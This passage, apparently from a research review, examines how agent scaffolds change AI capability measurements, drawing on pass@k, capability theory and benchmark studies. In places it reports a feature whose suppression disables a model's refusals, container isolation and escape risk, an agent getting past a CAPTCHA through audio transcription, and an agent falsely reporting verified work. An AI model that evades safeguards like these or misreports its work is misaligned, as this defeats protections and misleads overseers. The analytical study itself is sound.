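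By this test, InterpAgent is narrow mostly because of its instructions. A scaffold for much the same work can be narrower. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 that works out what individual components of a language model do. The agent can request four functions. One shows how the studied model splits a text into units, two measure what a component attends to and what it contributes to the prediction, and the last swaps in the component's output from a different text to see what changes. A separate program, not Claude, runs the functions and returns the results, so in principle Claude needs no instruction to use only these four. But the requests are written in Python syntax, and the limit holds only if the separate program rejects everything else. If it simply ran the text as Python, the agent would have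 a general tool.

Haklay and colleagues compared their agent with a one-shot version, in which the same backbone receives a fixed set of measurements and writes its explanation in a single pass without tools. The one-shot version did about as well on six tasks from published research. This may reassure an owner who worries that a tighter scaffold would produce worse research, but the comparison is not clean, because the backbone seems to have memorised the published answer to at least one task and could guess at others.

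Marin-Llobet and Ferrando report that revision helps. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, a revised explanation ranked above the one-shot original for about 79% of features. But up to four revised explanations were ranked against one original, and if all five were equally good, a revised one would come first 80% of the time. The French example suggests that revision sometimes helps a lot, but the win rate is only weak evidence that it usually does. Neither comparison tests the Python tool directly, but they give an owner little reason to think that an agent needs to write its own code to explain features well.

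### Tools that run code

Someone might object that an agent that can run code is a general agent, whatever job its prompt describes, because a programming language can express any computation. There is good evidence that code is a general tool. *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (2026) describes an agent that worked on tasks from several domains with only a command line, a file editor and a way to finish. An interpretability agent with a Python tool has roughly the same equipment.

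But an agent that can compute anything may still be limited in what it can affect. Code in an isolated environment can't open a connection that the environment lacks, read a file that nobody put there, or spend money without a key. Even if the agent writes an excellent program for breaking into a bank, the program can't connect to one. The prompt for the general-purpose agent describes its environment as a safe, isolated space, but software has to enforce that isolation.

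InterpAgent's owner could do this without changing the job much. The smaller Gemma-2 models can run on the same machine, and the owner could download the Neuronpedia examples in advance. The Python tool could run in a *container*, a closed-off part of the machine with its own files and, in this case, no network. The model calls inside FeatureExplainer's code are harder to handle because they have to reach a model outside the container. The owner could keep the access key outside the container and pass the calls through a gateway, a small program that counts them and forwards them only to the approved model. The agent could still use the gateway to run the backbone under new instructions, but the answers would come back into the same container, so the second scaffold would have no more access to the outside than the first.

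All of this depends on the isolation working. A bug in the container, a gateway that forwards more than it should, or a password left in a file would put B(H) above 0, and a more able model is more likely to find the gap. The owner then still has to ask how able the backbone is, but only about the abilities that would help an agent get out.

Isolation also can't remove effects that the job itself requires. In one test, a user asked InterpAgent for a feature related to hazardous content and mentioned explosives. The agent found one, a pattern of internal activity in a Gemma-2 model. When the agent strongly suppressed that pattern in the instruction-following version of the model, the model stopped refusing a hazardous request but still refused an unrelated illicit one. The demonstration covers only a few prompts, but interpretability researchers want findings like this, and this one is also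 a way to disable a safeguard. A perfectly isolated agent could have reported it in the permitted format. After the agent had finished, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando had to decide for themselves to leave the feature's number and the recipe out of their paper.

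## The case that latent capability depends on what counts as drawing it out

Both previous arguments rely on a decision about which scaffolds to consider. People who attribute capability to the weights consider every scaffold that somebody might plausibly use, while people who attribute it to the deployed system consider only the one that is running. On a third view, a model has no definite latent capability until someone makes that decision, just as there is no definite answer to how high an athlete can jump until someone says whether she may use a pole.

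In the earlier notation, L(M, S) has a value for every S, but there is no L(M). This matters because people don't all have roughly the same S in mind, and a reasonable change to S can reverse which of two models looks more capable.

Even taking a maximum is open to dispute. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory behind AI evaluations, compares four theories of capability in which a model's results depend partly on how the tester words each question. All four recover the model's ability only as an average over natural variations in the wording. A model that answers well under one wording in ten has a low average and a high maximum, so it would get very different ratings under the two definitions.

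### What a model would do if it tried

Philosophers faced a version of this problem long before language models. We say that a sleeping swimmer can swim, even though she would do badly if someone threw her into a pool. One answer, which goes back at least to G. E. Moore, is that a person can do something if she would do it were she to try. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, adapt this *conditional analysis* to machine learning.

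They identify a model with its weights and architecture. Everything around it, including the prompts and the scaffold, counts as *background conditions*, like the lighting in a room where an expert inspects a vase. A model can then do X if, under some set of background conditions and across a suitable range of test questions, its output reliably succeeds whenever the best explanation of that output is that it was directed at doing X.

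Because the definition requires success only under some set of conditions, a failure in one scaffold doesn't count against the model if it succeeds in another. The success must also be reliable, which rules out lucky guesses. Harding and Sharadin imagine a model called UNIFORM, which ignores its input and picks every word at random. It could in principle write a correct proof, but nobody would say that it can do mathematics.

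Harding and Sharadin don't assume that models have intentions, so they replace the condition of trying with a behavioural test of what the output is directed at. A model counts as trying to do X if its output changes when something relevant to X changes in the input, and stays the same when something irrelevant changes. Suppose a model answers 57 when a user asks for 23 + 34. If it is trying to add, it should answer differently when the user changes 23 to 24, and should still answer 57 when the user writes "plus" instead of the symbol. If the user had begun by telling the model to answer 57 to everything, the output would be just as correct, but it wouldn't change with the numbers, so it would be no evidence that the model can add.

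A tester discards the outputs that fail this check and counts the successes among the rest. The check would catch some real mistakes. BERT, an older language model, scored well on tests of whether one statement follows from another, largely because it used shortcuts such as answering yes when the statements shared enough words. Its scores fell on examples researchers wrote to make these shortcuts fail.

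The analysis also makes sense of refusals. Safety training usually makes a model try less often, but the model keeps the ability because it would still succeed if it tried. Likewise, if a perfect filter blocked every harmful output, Harding and Sharadin would say that the model kept its general ability and lacked only a "deployment-specific" one. On this account, each of the two earlier views is right about a different kind of ability.

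Suppose a model has been trained so thoroughly that no prompt could get it to try to write hate speech. We would want to say that the training had removed the ability, but by definition the model still has it if it would succeed when it tried. Harding and Sharadin suggest a fix from the philosophical literature, which is that a model has an ability only if at least one action practically available to it would lead to success if the model tried that action. They measure how available an action is by the probability that the model will write text that carries it out. After the training in this example, that probability is roughly zero, so the model no longer has the ability.

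The repair works, but the probability depends on which background conditions we choose to allow. A brief round of fine-tuning might restore behaviour that no prompt could. Harding and Sharadin treat the fine-tuned model as a different model, though they accept that brief fine-tuning is indirect evidence about the original. So, as the third view holds, whether the perfectly trained model has lost its ability depends on whether S contains only prompts.

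### A model with a chess engine

Suppose a language model loses to beginners at chess, and someone gives it a tool that returns a chess engine's best move. The model now only has to pass on the position and copy the reply. It would beat the strongest human players, though its weights have not changed. Most people would say that the tool added this ability rather than revealed it.

The behavioural test for trying doesn't explain why. The model's output changes if we move a piece on the board but not if we reword the request. The best explanation seems to be that the output was directed at playing good chess, and it succeeds. So if the engine is a background condition, the model can play chess better than any human.

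Harding and Sharadin have a possible reply, which is that an especially complex scaffold may amount to a new architecture, and so a new model. But the code that connects a chess engine to a model is short, so complexity seems the wrong measure. Their more general rule is to count a feature as part of the model to the extent that testers hold it fixed in every evaluation. They regard the choice of what to count as largely a matter of convention, which is close to conceding the third view.

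A more direct check is to replace the model with a ten-line program that forwards the position and copies the answer. If the program plays just as well, the model's weights contribute nothing to the strength of the play. A ten-line program couldn't replace the model in the agent that had to find out who produced *Blow Out*, because it couldn't read one passage and work out whom to search for next. Most of that agent's success therefore depends on the weights.

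Many cases fall between these two. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), stronger models wrote scaffolds to help weaker ones with tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe. The scaffolds raised GPT-5.4-mini's scores by 0.275 on average, and the best one raised its score from 0.489 to 0.912. The paper describes the stronger model as a compiler, which does the structural reasoning once and stores it in the scaffold, while the weaker model does the rest. Some of the ability behind the final answers therefore came from the stronger model. Since the weaker model still did part of the work, the scaffold seems to have both added ability and drawn out ability the weaker model already had.

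Without any restriction on S, the definition of latent capability fails. In *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans (2023) connected an unmodified Google model, Flan-U-PaLM 540B, to an external memory. On each turn, a simple program fetches a prompt from the memory and sends it to the model. The program then carries out any instructions in the reply, such as to store a 1 in a certain place or to fetch a certain prompt next. For nearly every prompt, the model only has to choose between two given instructions, depending on whether a symbol is 0 or 1.

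Fifteen such prompts are enough to imitate a universal Turing machine, a simple device that can run any computer program, including a chess engine, if it has enough memory and time. If S contains every scaffold of this sort, with any program already in its memory, then any model that can follow the fifteen prompts has the highest possible latent capability at everything a program can do, and L would be the same for a weak model as for a strong one.

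Removing the external memory from S isn't enough. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) acknowledges that the 2023 result is weaker because the outside program does some of the computation. It then proves that an unaided model can also simulate a universal Turing machine if it can write unlimited text.

A usable S therefore needs at least two limits, one on outside information and one on work. Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, builds a theory around these limits. He compares what systems achieve with different amounts of work, and he keeps the allowance of outside information fixed because a hint can replace much of the work. He also considers where the system's boundary lies, since that determines what counts as outside information. If the system is only the model, everything the scaffold puts into the context is outside input. If the system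 is the whole workflow, a prompt that the scaffold writes is part of the system's own work, and only hints from elsewhere count as input. Similarly, a chess engine is part of the player if it is inside the boundary, but a source of very large hints if it is outside.

The boundary can also move. Sunehag mentions a neural network that learned from a chess engine's evaluations and can play strongly without searching. Training had moved part of the engine's competence into the network's weights.

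### How many attempts to allow

Part of the limit on work is the number of attempts. The usual measure is *pass@k*, the share of tasks that an agent solves at least once in k attempts, so pass@1 is simply the average rate of success. To estimate it, testers run the agent n times on each task, where n is at least k, and count the successes, c. The estimate for one task is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

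where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain only failures, and it is 0 if there are fewer than k failures. Suppose an agent succeeds in 3 of 10 runs and we want pass@2. There are 45 ways to choose two of the runs, and 21 of them contain only failures, so the estimate is 1 − 21/45, or about 0.53. The testers then average these estimates over all the tasks.

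Kim and colleagues used pass@k to study whether a better scaffold makes a model succeed more often on tasks it already solves sometimes, which they call elicitation, or lets it solve new tasks, which they call expansion. Claude Opus 5 wrote the new scaffolds. In each search, it inspected the code, scores and records of earlier versions and proposed up to 40 new ones, while the weights of the model under test stayed fixed. For comparison, Kim and colleagues ran a stronger system with the original scaffold.

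| Tasks | Model with the new scaffold | Stronger system with the original scaffold | Attempts per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification: diagnoses from symptoms (212 tasks), criminal charges (100) and chemical reactants (100) | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-OSS-120B | 64 |
| HotpotQA: questions that need several documents (300) | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B | 128 |
| AppWorld: errands in simulated apps (168) | GPT-OSS-120B, medium reasoning effort | The same model, high reasoning effort | 128 |

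The number in each model's name is roughly its size in billions of weights.

The criminal charges come from a test called LawBench. Both scaffolds draw on the same 200 labelled cases. The original shows the model a fresh selection of them each time, while the new one builds a memory from them and retrieves the ones that seem relevant. On a single attempt, the 20B model with the new scaffold was right 44.00% of the time, 16.05 percentage points more often than the 120B model with the original. Its lead disappeared at 11 attempts. After 64 attempts, the 20B model had solved 56 of the 100 cases at least once, and the 120B model had solved 60.

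With the original scaffold, the 20B model was right 18.86% of the time and solved 53 cases at least once in 64 attempts per case. With the new scaffold, it solved 49 of those cases and 7 new ones, but missed the other 4. Average success rose by 25.14 percentage points, of which 21.02 came from the 49 cases solved with both scaffolds. Most of the improvement was therefore elicitation in Kim and colleagues' sense, because the model became more reliable on cases it could already sometimes solve.

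Which model is better at naming charges depends on how many attempts are allowed. The comparison at 64 attempts is also fragile, because the difference is only four cases. When Kim and colleagues prepared the new scaffold's memory once, instead of rebuilding it for every attempt, the 20B model solved 53 cases, the same number as with the original scaffold.

A large number of attempts can also make pass@k meaningless. Kim and colleagues report that a program picking labels at random in the diagnosis test would solve 31.08% of the tasks within 8 attempts. By the same formula, it would solve about 95% within 64. The 20B model solved 95.75% with the original scaffold and 94.81% with the new one, so its scores at 64 attempts are barely distinguishable from guessing. Kim and colleagues recognise the problem and show that both scaffolds do much better than guessing at 4 and 8 attempts. Guessing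 is less of a problem in LawBench, where the model has to produce a set of charges rather than pick one label from a list.

One remedy is to require a minimum rate of success. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) defines a model's capability as the set of tasks on which its chance of success exceeds a chosen threshold, which excludes lucky guesses. But the right threshold depends on the purpose. Harding and Sharadin observe that for some harmful abilities we might worry if the model succeeds in any situation. One success in 64 attempts is too few for a hospital that needs correct diagnoses, but it may be enough for a burglar trying to open an electronic lock.

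### A hundred failures with one cause

An agent using Qwen3-8B failed in all 128 runs to answer a HotpotQA question about who produced *Blow Out*. If the runs were independent, a tester who had seen only those failures could be 95% confident that the agent's chance of answering this question was below about 2.3% per run.

That would be correct about the agent but badly wrong about the model, which succeeded in 95% of runs with the revised scaffold. Every failure came from a badly chosen second search. Another thousand runs with the original scaffold would have given the tester a more precise estimate of J(M, H) for that scaffold, but no information about any other member of S.

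The seven LawBench cases that the 20B model solved only with the new scaffold show the same pattern. With the original scaffold, it failed all 64 attempts at each case, which would have looked like strong evidence that it lacked the ability. With the new one, it succeeded about two-thirds of the time on average, judging by how much these cases added to the overall score.

People could still disagree about whether the new scaffold drew out an ability or added one. In the HotpotQA case, both scaffolds had the same documents, search engine, and limits on calls and searches. If the system being judged is the whole workflow, the new scaffold received no extra information and made better use of what was there. If the system is only the weights, the passage about the producer is outside help, and the scaffold supplied the fact that the question asked for. In either case, Claude Opus 5, which wrote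 the scaffold, came up with the idea of searching for the new name.

To show that a model lacks an ability, testers have to vary the scaffold as well as repeat the runs. Kim and colleagues did this for the hard questions in HotpotQA. Across all 40 scaffolds from one search, Qwen3-8B solved fewer of these questions than Qwen3-32B did with the original scaffold, at every number of attempts. A further search focused on hard questions raised the smaller model's average success to 59.28%, almost equal to the larger model's 59.51%. But within 128 attempts, the smaller model solved 73.17% of the hard questions, while the larger model solved 78.05%.

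This is much better evidence of a limit in the weights than 128 failures with one scaffold, but it is far from conclusive. The percentages seem to come from only 41 questions, of which the smaller model solved 30 and the larger one 32. Claude Opus 5 also designed all of the scaffolds, so they may share its weaknesses. On the hard AppWorld tasks, however, new scaffolds raised the share of tasks the model could solve from 82.54% to between 88.89% and 92.06%. The best of these results only matched the same model's result with the original scaffold and more reasoning effort.

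### A search made of simple lookups

A model that can do every step of a task may be unable to do the whole task alone. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (Gai, Block and Risteski, 2026) gives a mathematical argument for this and tests the idea with experiments. People who think capability lies in the weights can reply that the new scaffold would have failed if the model couldn't already do each step, but that doesn't show the model could do the whole task alone.

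The task in this argument is to decide whether any route leads from a starting point s to a target t on a map of N points, some of which are joined by one-way links. The model only answers whether a link runs from one given point to another, which needs no reasoning because the answer is an entry in a table.

The scaffold uses these answers to run a *breadth-first search*. It keeps a list of all the points it has reached and a second list, the frontier, of those it reached in the latest round. In each round it queries the model about links from the frontier to points it hasn't reached yet. The points it finds join the main list and become the next frontier. When a round finds nothing new, the scaffold stops and outputs yes if t is on the main list. If links run from s to a, a to b and b to t, the first round finds a, the second b and the third t. The search takes at most N² queries, and the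 scaffold needs memory proportional to N.

Without the scaffold, a model shown the whole map has to answer in one pass through its layers. The number of layers is fixed, but a route can get longer as the map gets bigger. Under standard assumptions about numerical precision, a model answering this way can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems solvable by fixed-depth circuits that may include gates that take majority votes and whose size grows at most polynomially with the input.

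A short chain of thought doesn't change this. If the chain's length grows only logarithmically with the input's length, the number of possible chains grows only polynomially. A circuit can check all of them in parallel with two extra layers, so the problem is still in TC⁰.

The remaining step is to show why finding routes is hard. A class called NL contains the problems that a computer can solve with a tiny, logarithmic amount of memory if it is allowed to guess. A simple conversion turns any problem in NL into a question about routes on a map, so if a TC⁰ circuit could answer every such question, TC⁰ would contain all of NL. Most complexity theorists believe TC⁰ doesn't contain all of NL, but nobody has proved this. If they are right, no model with a fixed number of layers and a short chain of thought can answer the route question correctly for every map, however much training it receives.

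The theorem is about all maps of every size, so a particular model might still handle every map anyone gives it. The argument also doesn't apply to a model with a longer chain of thought, because the model can then write out the search itself. Gai and colleagues saw something similar when they trained small models on arithmetic problems with 20 steps. A model that had learned to write out at least 19 steps did as well alone as in a scaffold, but models that had learned to write out only a few did far worse alone.

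Under the replacement check, the route-finding agent looks a lot like the chess player. A plain table could answer the scaffold's questions as well as the model does, so all of the searching ability is in the scaffold. The arithmetic scaffold also has outside help, because it compares each step the model proposes with the correct one.

The experiment with competition mathematics is a cleaner test because its scaffold has no checker and all the mathematics comes from the model. Gai and colleagues arranged calls to a small open model, Qwen3-1.7B, in a tree. At the bottom, the model writes separate solutions to the same problem. At each higher level, each call reads a few solutions from the level below and writes a new one, until a single solution remains at the top. The largest tree has levels of 64, 16, 4 and 1 solutions, for a total of 85 calls. It was 43.6% accurate, compared with about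 31% for a single call.

The researchers then tried to train this gain into the weights. They trained a copy of the same model, the student, on records of runs that had ended with a correct answer, so that it would write out the whole process in one reply. The students levelled off near 36%, and those that learned from the deepest trees did worse. Methods that adjusted more of the weights during training barely helped, but a student with 4 billion weights closed the gap.

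The larger student may have succeeded for reasons other than having room for the whole search. A model with 4 billion weights is probably better at these problems to begin with. Gai and colleagues had also turned off the base model's longer reasoning mode, and a student that could reason at length might have recovered more of the gain. Their experiments with brackets and a box-pushing puzzle support their explanation, though not uniformly. Students of the same size as the scaffolded models they learned from never matched them, however much training they had. Larger students outperformed the scaffolded model in some settings, but with one search method none of them matched it.

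These results make it hard to claim, without qualification, that everything a scaffold yields was already in the model's weights. The claim is true of the individual replies, since the same weights produced all 85 in the mathematics tree. But the small model couldn't produce the combined result in one reply, even after being trained to do so, so part of the agent's ability came from how the scaffold arranged the calls. The inequality J(M, H) ≤ L(M, S) still holds, because L is a maximum over scaffolds, which can include the 85-call tree, rather than a measure of what the model can do alone.

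### What the weights make possible with cheap additions

People who think the weights set the limit can accept nearly all of this and still reply that it makes little difference to risk. A breadth-first search takes a few lines of code, the mathematics tree needs a handful of prompts, and anyone can download a chess engine. Anyone who obtains the weights can soon have everything the model can do with such additions. If a model in a free scaffold could help someone shut down a power station, the danger would be the same whether the scaffold had revealed the ability or added it.

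This reply is persuasive because it replaces a dispute about words with a question about costs. For assessing risk, what people could afford to build or run is a better criterion for S than whether a method merely draws out capability the model already has.

The chess engine example shows that the criterion needs refining. A model with an engine plays superb chess, but so does the engine alone, so releasing the weights gives nobody access to better chess. The risk from the weights is the difference between what people could do with both the weights and the additions and what they could do with the additions alone. For the mathematics tree, this difference is the agent's whole score, since the prompts solve nothing without a model.

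Repeated attempts are useful mainly when someone can recognise a success. An attacker can make use of sixty-four guesses at a password if the system reports which one is right. But a person who can't tell which of sixty-four proposed sets of criminal charges is correct gains little from having them all, so pass@1 is the more relevant figure in that case. An assessor therefore has to consider how the attacker would check the results, as well as how many runs the attacker could pay for.

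Even then, the answer will change over time, because additions are getting easier to make and strong models can now write scaffolds for weaker ones, as in *AI4AI at Test-Time*. Old weights could become more dangerous because another company has released a model that is good at building scaffolds.

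## How far scores change with the scaffold

We can only find out by experiment how much an addition to the scaffold raises a score, and the results vary. In some experiments, changing the scaffold moves a model's score by 25 percentage points or more. In others, scaffolds that companies built for their own models do no better than a plain loop.

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, looked for large effects under controlled conditions. GAIA tests general assistants with questions that require browsing the web, reading files and reasoning over several steps. Starace preregistered the hypotheses and design, then ran five models in three scaffolds on 139 questions, with three attempts at each. Of these questions, 53 were from difficulty Level 1 and 86 from Level 2. Of 6,255 planned runs, 5,907 finished.

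One scaffold was a standard ReAct loop. In the planner-actor-rater scaffold, the same model planned in one call, acted on the plan with tools in a second, and in a third either accepted the answer or sent it back. In the planner-then-executor scaffold, the model wrote a plan without using tools, and a fresh call to the same model carried it out.

The biggest difference was for Claude Opus 4.7 on the Level 2 questions. It answered 56% correctly in the ReAct loop and 84% in the planner-actor-rater.

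The 28-point gap is probably too large. Partway through the study, Anthropic's servers began returning an error code that the company's software could not read, and 314 runs ended early. All of them used Anthropic models in the two scaffolds with a planner. The gap excludes these runs, and counting them as failures reduces it to 14 points. The error tended to occur after a scaffold had trimmed earlier web addresses from the context, so the lost runs were probably long ones on harder questions, and excluding them inflates the scores of those two scaffolds. The true gap is likely between 14 and 28 points.

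The scaffolds also had different tools. The ReAct loop gave the model a web browser to steer from page to page, while the other two had a search tool and a text editor. Starace acknowledges that any comparison with the ReAct loop therefore measures the effects of tools and structure together. To separate these effects as far as the data allow, the table gives the gap in percentage points between the best and worst of all three scaffolds, then the gap between the two with the same tools, without the runs that the error ended.

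| Model | Level 1, all three | Level 1, same tools | Level 2, all three | Level 2, same tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 26.2 | 26.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13.4 | 0.5 | 22.1 | 3.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 27.9 | 1.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.7 | 1.3 | 16.7 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.8 | 0.6 | 5.8 | 4.3 |

With equal tools, Opus's gap at Level 2 nearly vanishes. Judging by the confidence intervals, only Haiku at both levels and Gemini at Level 2 still have a gap distinguishable from zero. The smallest gaps in the table mean very little. Each gap is the best of several noisy scores minus the worst, so it can't be negative, and noise alone would produce a gap between three identical scaffolds.

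Starace had predicted that stronger models would vary less. This held at Level 1 for Anthropic's three models, whose gaps fell from 25 points for Haiku, the weakest, to 3 for Opus. But Opus varied most of all at Level 2, and Starace concludes that the elicitation gap "is not guaranteed to shrink as models improve". With equal tools, however, the Anthropic gaps at Level 2 were about 26, 4 and 1 points, which is close to what Starace predicted. The prediction seems to have failed at Level 2 mostly because the ReAct loop had different tools, which held Opus back more than they did Haiku.

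The study has other weaknesses. Starace switched off the models' extended reasoning to save money, although the registered plan had it on, so the gaps may differ when people use the models normally. The answers to these GAIA questions are public, so the models may have memorised some. The study is also the work of one independent researcher.

### Two scores on the same day

The gap was even larger for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games whose rules the model must work out as it plays. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026 by the benchmark's organiser, ARC Prize, reports scores of 62.7% with one scaffold and 99.9% with another.

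The two scaffolds differ in what the model keeps from one move to the next. The "Standard" scaffold is minimal and treats every company's models alike, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The "Provider Adapter" uses features designed by OpenAI that preserve the model's earlier reasoning between requests, in a form outsiders can't read, and condense long conversations so that the model can keep using its earlier work. The run with the better score also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

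TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter even with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than in the Standard scaffold at maximum effort. There was presumably little reasoning to carry forward at that setting, so the condensed record of the game probably accounts for much of the improvement.

OpenAI had noticed the same problem with an earlier model. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in the official scaffold, which discarded its reasoning after each action, and 38.3% when OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the older context. These scores may not be comparable, since they differ by a factor of nearly five, while OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) claims only a tripling. OpenAI also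 describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the official leaderboard, but Sol solved all six levels with the two settings on.

It isn't obvious which score is fairer. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet responded to OpenAI's results by saying that a scaffold must not contain knowledge of the benchmark but can use general settings that are available to every customer. ARC Prize now reports the two kinds of score separately because it considers them useful for different questions. Someone comparing companies' models under the same conditions might prefer the Standard score. For a risk assessment, the 99.9% score is the better guide, because anyone who pays for the model can turn on the same features.

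### Rankings that reverse

Changing the scaffold can also change which model scores highest. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in four scaffolds on three collections of computer tasks. It also tested Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code and GPT-6 Astra in Codex, the scaffolds that Anthropic and OpenAI make for their own models.

One collection, Terminal-Bench 4, consists of hard command-line tasks. Opus 5 solved 36 of the 63 tasks in OpenHands but only 19 in PI, a lean scaffold with four tools. GPT-6 Astra did better in PI, where it solved 38 tasks, than in OpenHands, where it solved 31. Opus 5 therefore led by 8 percentage points in OpenHands and trailed by 30 in PI, so a tester who used only one scaffold could have ranked either model first.

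Li and colleagues counted one run per task, so a difference of three or four tasks could easily be luck, though a difference of 17 is much less likely to be. But the scaffolds differed in their tools, time limits and handling of long contexts, so the scores alone can't show which of these caused the difference. Reversals may also be uncommon. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026), which Starace cites, covered 33 scaffolds and found that the agents' ranking stayed stable even where their scores shifted.

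Records of individual runs show how the scaffold can determine whether a model passes. In one task, a model called Kimi K3 had to move some text to the left side of an image using the PI scaffold. It sent the image editor GIMP a command that left the program waiting for input forever. PI sets no time limit on commands unless the model asks for one, so the command kept running until the run ended after 40 minutes with no output file. Kimi made the same mistake in another scaffold, openJiuwen, which stopped the command after five minutes and reported a timeout. Kimi then found the error in its script, discovered that GIMP had already saved the image, checked it and passed.

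Once Kimi had a sign that something had gone wrong, it found and diagnosed its mistake without help. This was typical of the pairs of Terminal-Bench runs that Li and colleagues examined closely, in which the models themselves initiated 180 of 192 responses to failures. Success usually depended on whether the scaffold returned the error in a form the model could use.

### Plain loops that keep up

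There is also good evidence that elaborate scaffolds add little. In February 2026, METR tested whether Claude Code and Codex would beat the general scaffolds it uses for its own measurements. It measured each agent's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the agent has a 50% chance of completing.

METR compared Claude Code with a simple ReAct loop, using Claude Opus 4.5 in both, and Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of *bootstrap samples*. Using GPT-5, it compared Codex with Triframe. Before each action, Triframe makes one model call for advice, several to propose actions, and more to rate the proposals, then carries out the best one. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5% of bootstrap samples.

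A researcher makes a bootstrap sample by drawing at random from the original results, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and then recalculates the time horizon for both scaffolds. Over many samples, the share in which one scaffold wins indicates how much its lead depends on which results happened to be in the test. For Opus 4.5, the share was 50.7%, which is so close to half that the results don't favour either scaffold. Codex won in only 14.5% of samples, which leans towards Triframe but isn't statistically significant by the usual standard (roughly, below 2.5% or above 97.5%).

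These percentages don't measure success rates or the size of any difference between scaffolds. A share near 50% could mean that the two scaffolds perform equally well, or that the test was too small to detect a real difference. METR concludes only that the choice of scaffold "doesn't make a huge difference" for these two models.

METR also checked whether the test was unfair to the company scaffolds. It rescored runs in which its software had rejected correct answers because of stray spaces or line breaks. It then gave Opus 4.5 in Claude Code four times as many tokens, the units of text that models read and write, and the time horizon barely changed. The test may still have been unfair because people normally use Claude Code and Codex interactively, whereas METR's agents worked alone. GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs by offering further help, although there was no user to respond.

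*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, by Vats and Golev (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026), tested two models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5, in three public scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. For the same model, the success rates of any two scaffolds differed by at most 8 points, and only the largest difference was statistically distinguishable from zero. With 50 tasks, 8 points is only four tasks, so the study could have missed a moderate effect on success. Token use varied far more, with one scaffold using up to 40 times as many tokens per solved task as another.

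If one scaffold costs 40 times as much per success as another, an operator with a fixed budget gets far fewer successes from it. How much the scaffold matters therefore depends on whether a tester limits the number of attempts or the money spent. In Li and colleagues' study, GPT-6 Astra solved 60% of the Terminal-Bench tasks in the PI scaffold at $4.66 per task, but only 52% in DeepSeek Harness at $19.94 per task.

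The idea that scaffolds add little to a well-trained model goes back at least to 2024, when METR compared the gains from training with the gains from its own work on agents. In a simple scaffold, an early GPT-4 that OpenAI had not yet trained to follow instructions succeeded on about 5% of METR's 195 tasks. A later version with that training succeeded on 30%, a gain METR reports as 26 points. METR then added better tools, changed the prompts, and had the agent generate eight possible actions at each step for a second model to choose from. These changes together raised the score by another 8 points, which was not statistically significant.

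This comparison is now mainly of historical interest, and it was slightly biased against scaffolds even then. METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the untrained model, so better prompts might have closed part of the 26-point gap. METR struggled to improve on a decent scaffold, but it also found that two public scaffolds did noticeably worse than its own simple one with the same model.

### Wasted effort and early stopping

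An agent with plenty of tools and time can still fall short of what its model can do because it uses its resources badly or stops before using them up. More money or time won't help much if the agent stops early.

METR saw Opus 4.5 in Claude Code waste queries on a task that limited how many times it could query a function. In several runs, the agent used most of its queries in an automatic script that didn't print the answers, so it learned nothing from them. The waste was milder in Starace's results. Averaged over the five models, the ReAct loop used 22 tool calls per attempt at Level 2, compared with about 6 for the planner-then-executor, and was usually no more accurate.

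An agent can stop early because it mistakes a failed attempt for a success. Kimi K3 failed 45 of the Terminal-Bench tasks in openJiuwen, and 35 of those runs ended with a report that it had verified every requirement. One of these tasks was to design a simulated games console whose picture matched a reference exactly. Kimi's design still had errors, but it compared two different frames of the video, got a perfect match, and declared the work finished. The scaffold then prompted it to check again. Kimi repeated the faulty comparison over seven more turns and again concluded that the work was finished.

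A scaffold can sometimes get a model to finish a task just by telling it to continue. GPT-6 Astra attempted the same web task in three scaffolds. Each time, it met a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out automated visitors, and stopped to ask the user to complete it. Two of the scaffolds ended the run there, with a score of zero. The third, openJiuwen, twice sent a standard message telling the model to continue with the original task. Astra then installed a speech recogniser, transcribed the audio version of the CAPTCHA, passed it and finished the task.

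The model could produce this behaviour in all three scaffolds. The difference here came from one routine sentence, which changed the model's propensity rather than its ability. Li and colleagues also point out that asking a human, which scored zero, may be what an operator would have wanted.

### Why the results disagree

The researchers disagree partly because they compare different things. Most of the large gaps are between the best scaffold and the worst, while METR compared Claude Code and Codex with scaffolds it already relied on. METR had matched its own scaffolds to the models, since preliminary measurements suggested that Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe.

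The same pattern appears in Li and colleagues' results. Opus 5's scores on Terminal-Bench varied by 27 points across scaffolds, but its best two scaffolds were only 8 points apart. GPT-6 Astra's best two were 5 points apart, and on the other two collections neither model's best two differed by more than 4 points. So both findings can be true of one model when several scaffolds score near the top and at least one scores far below.

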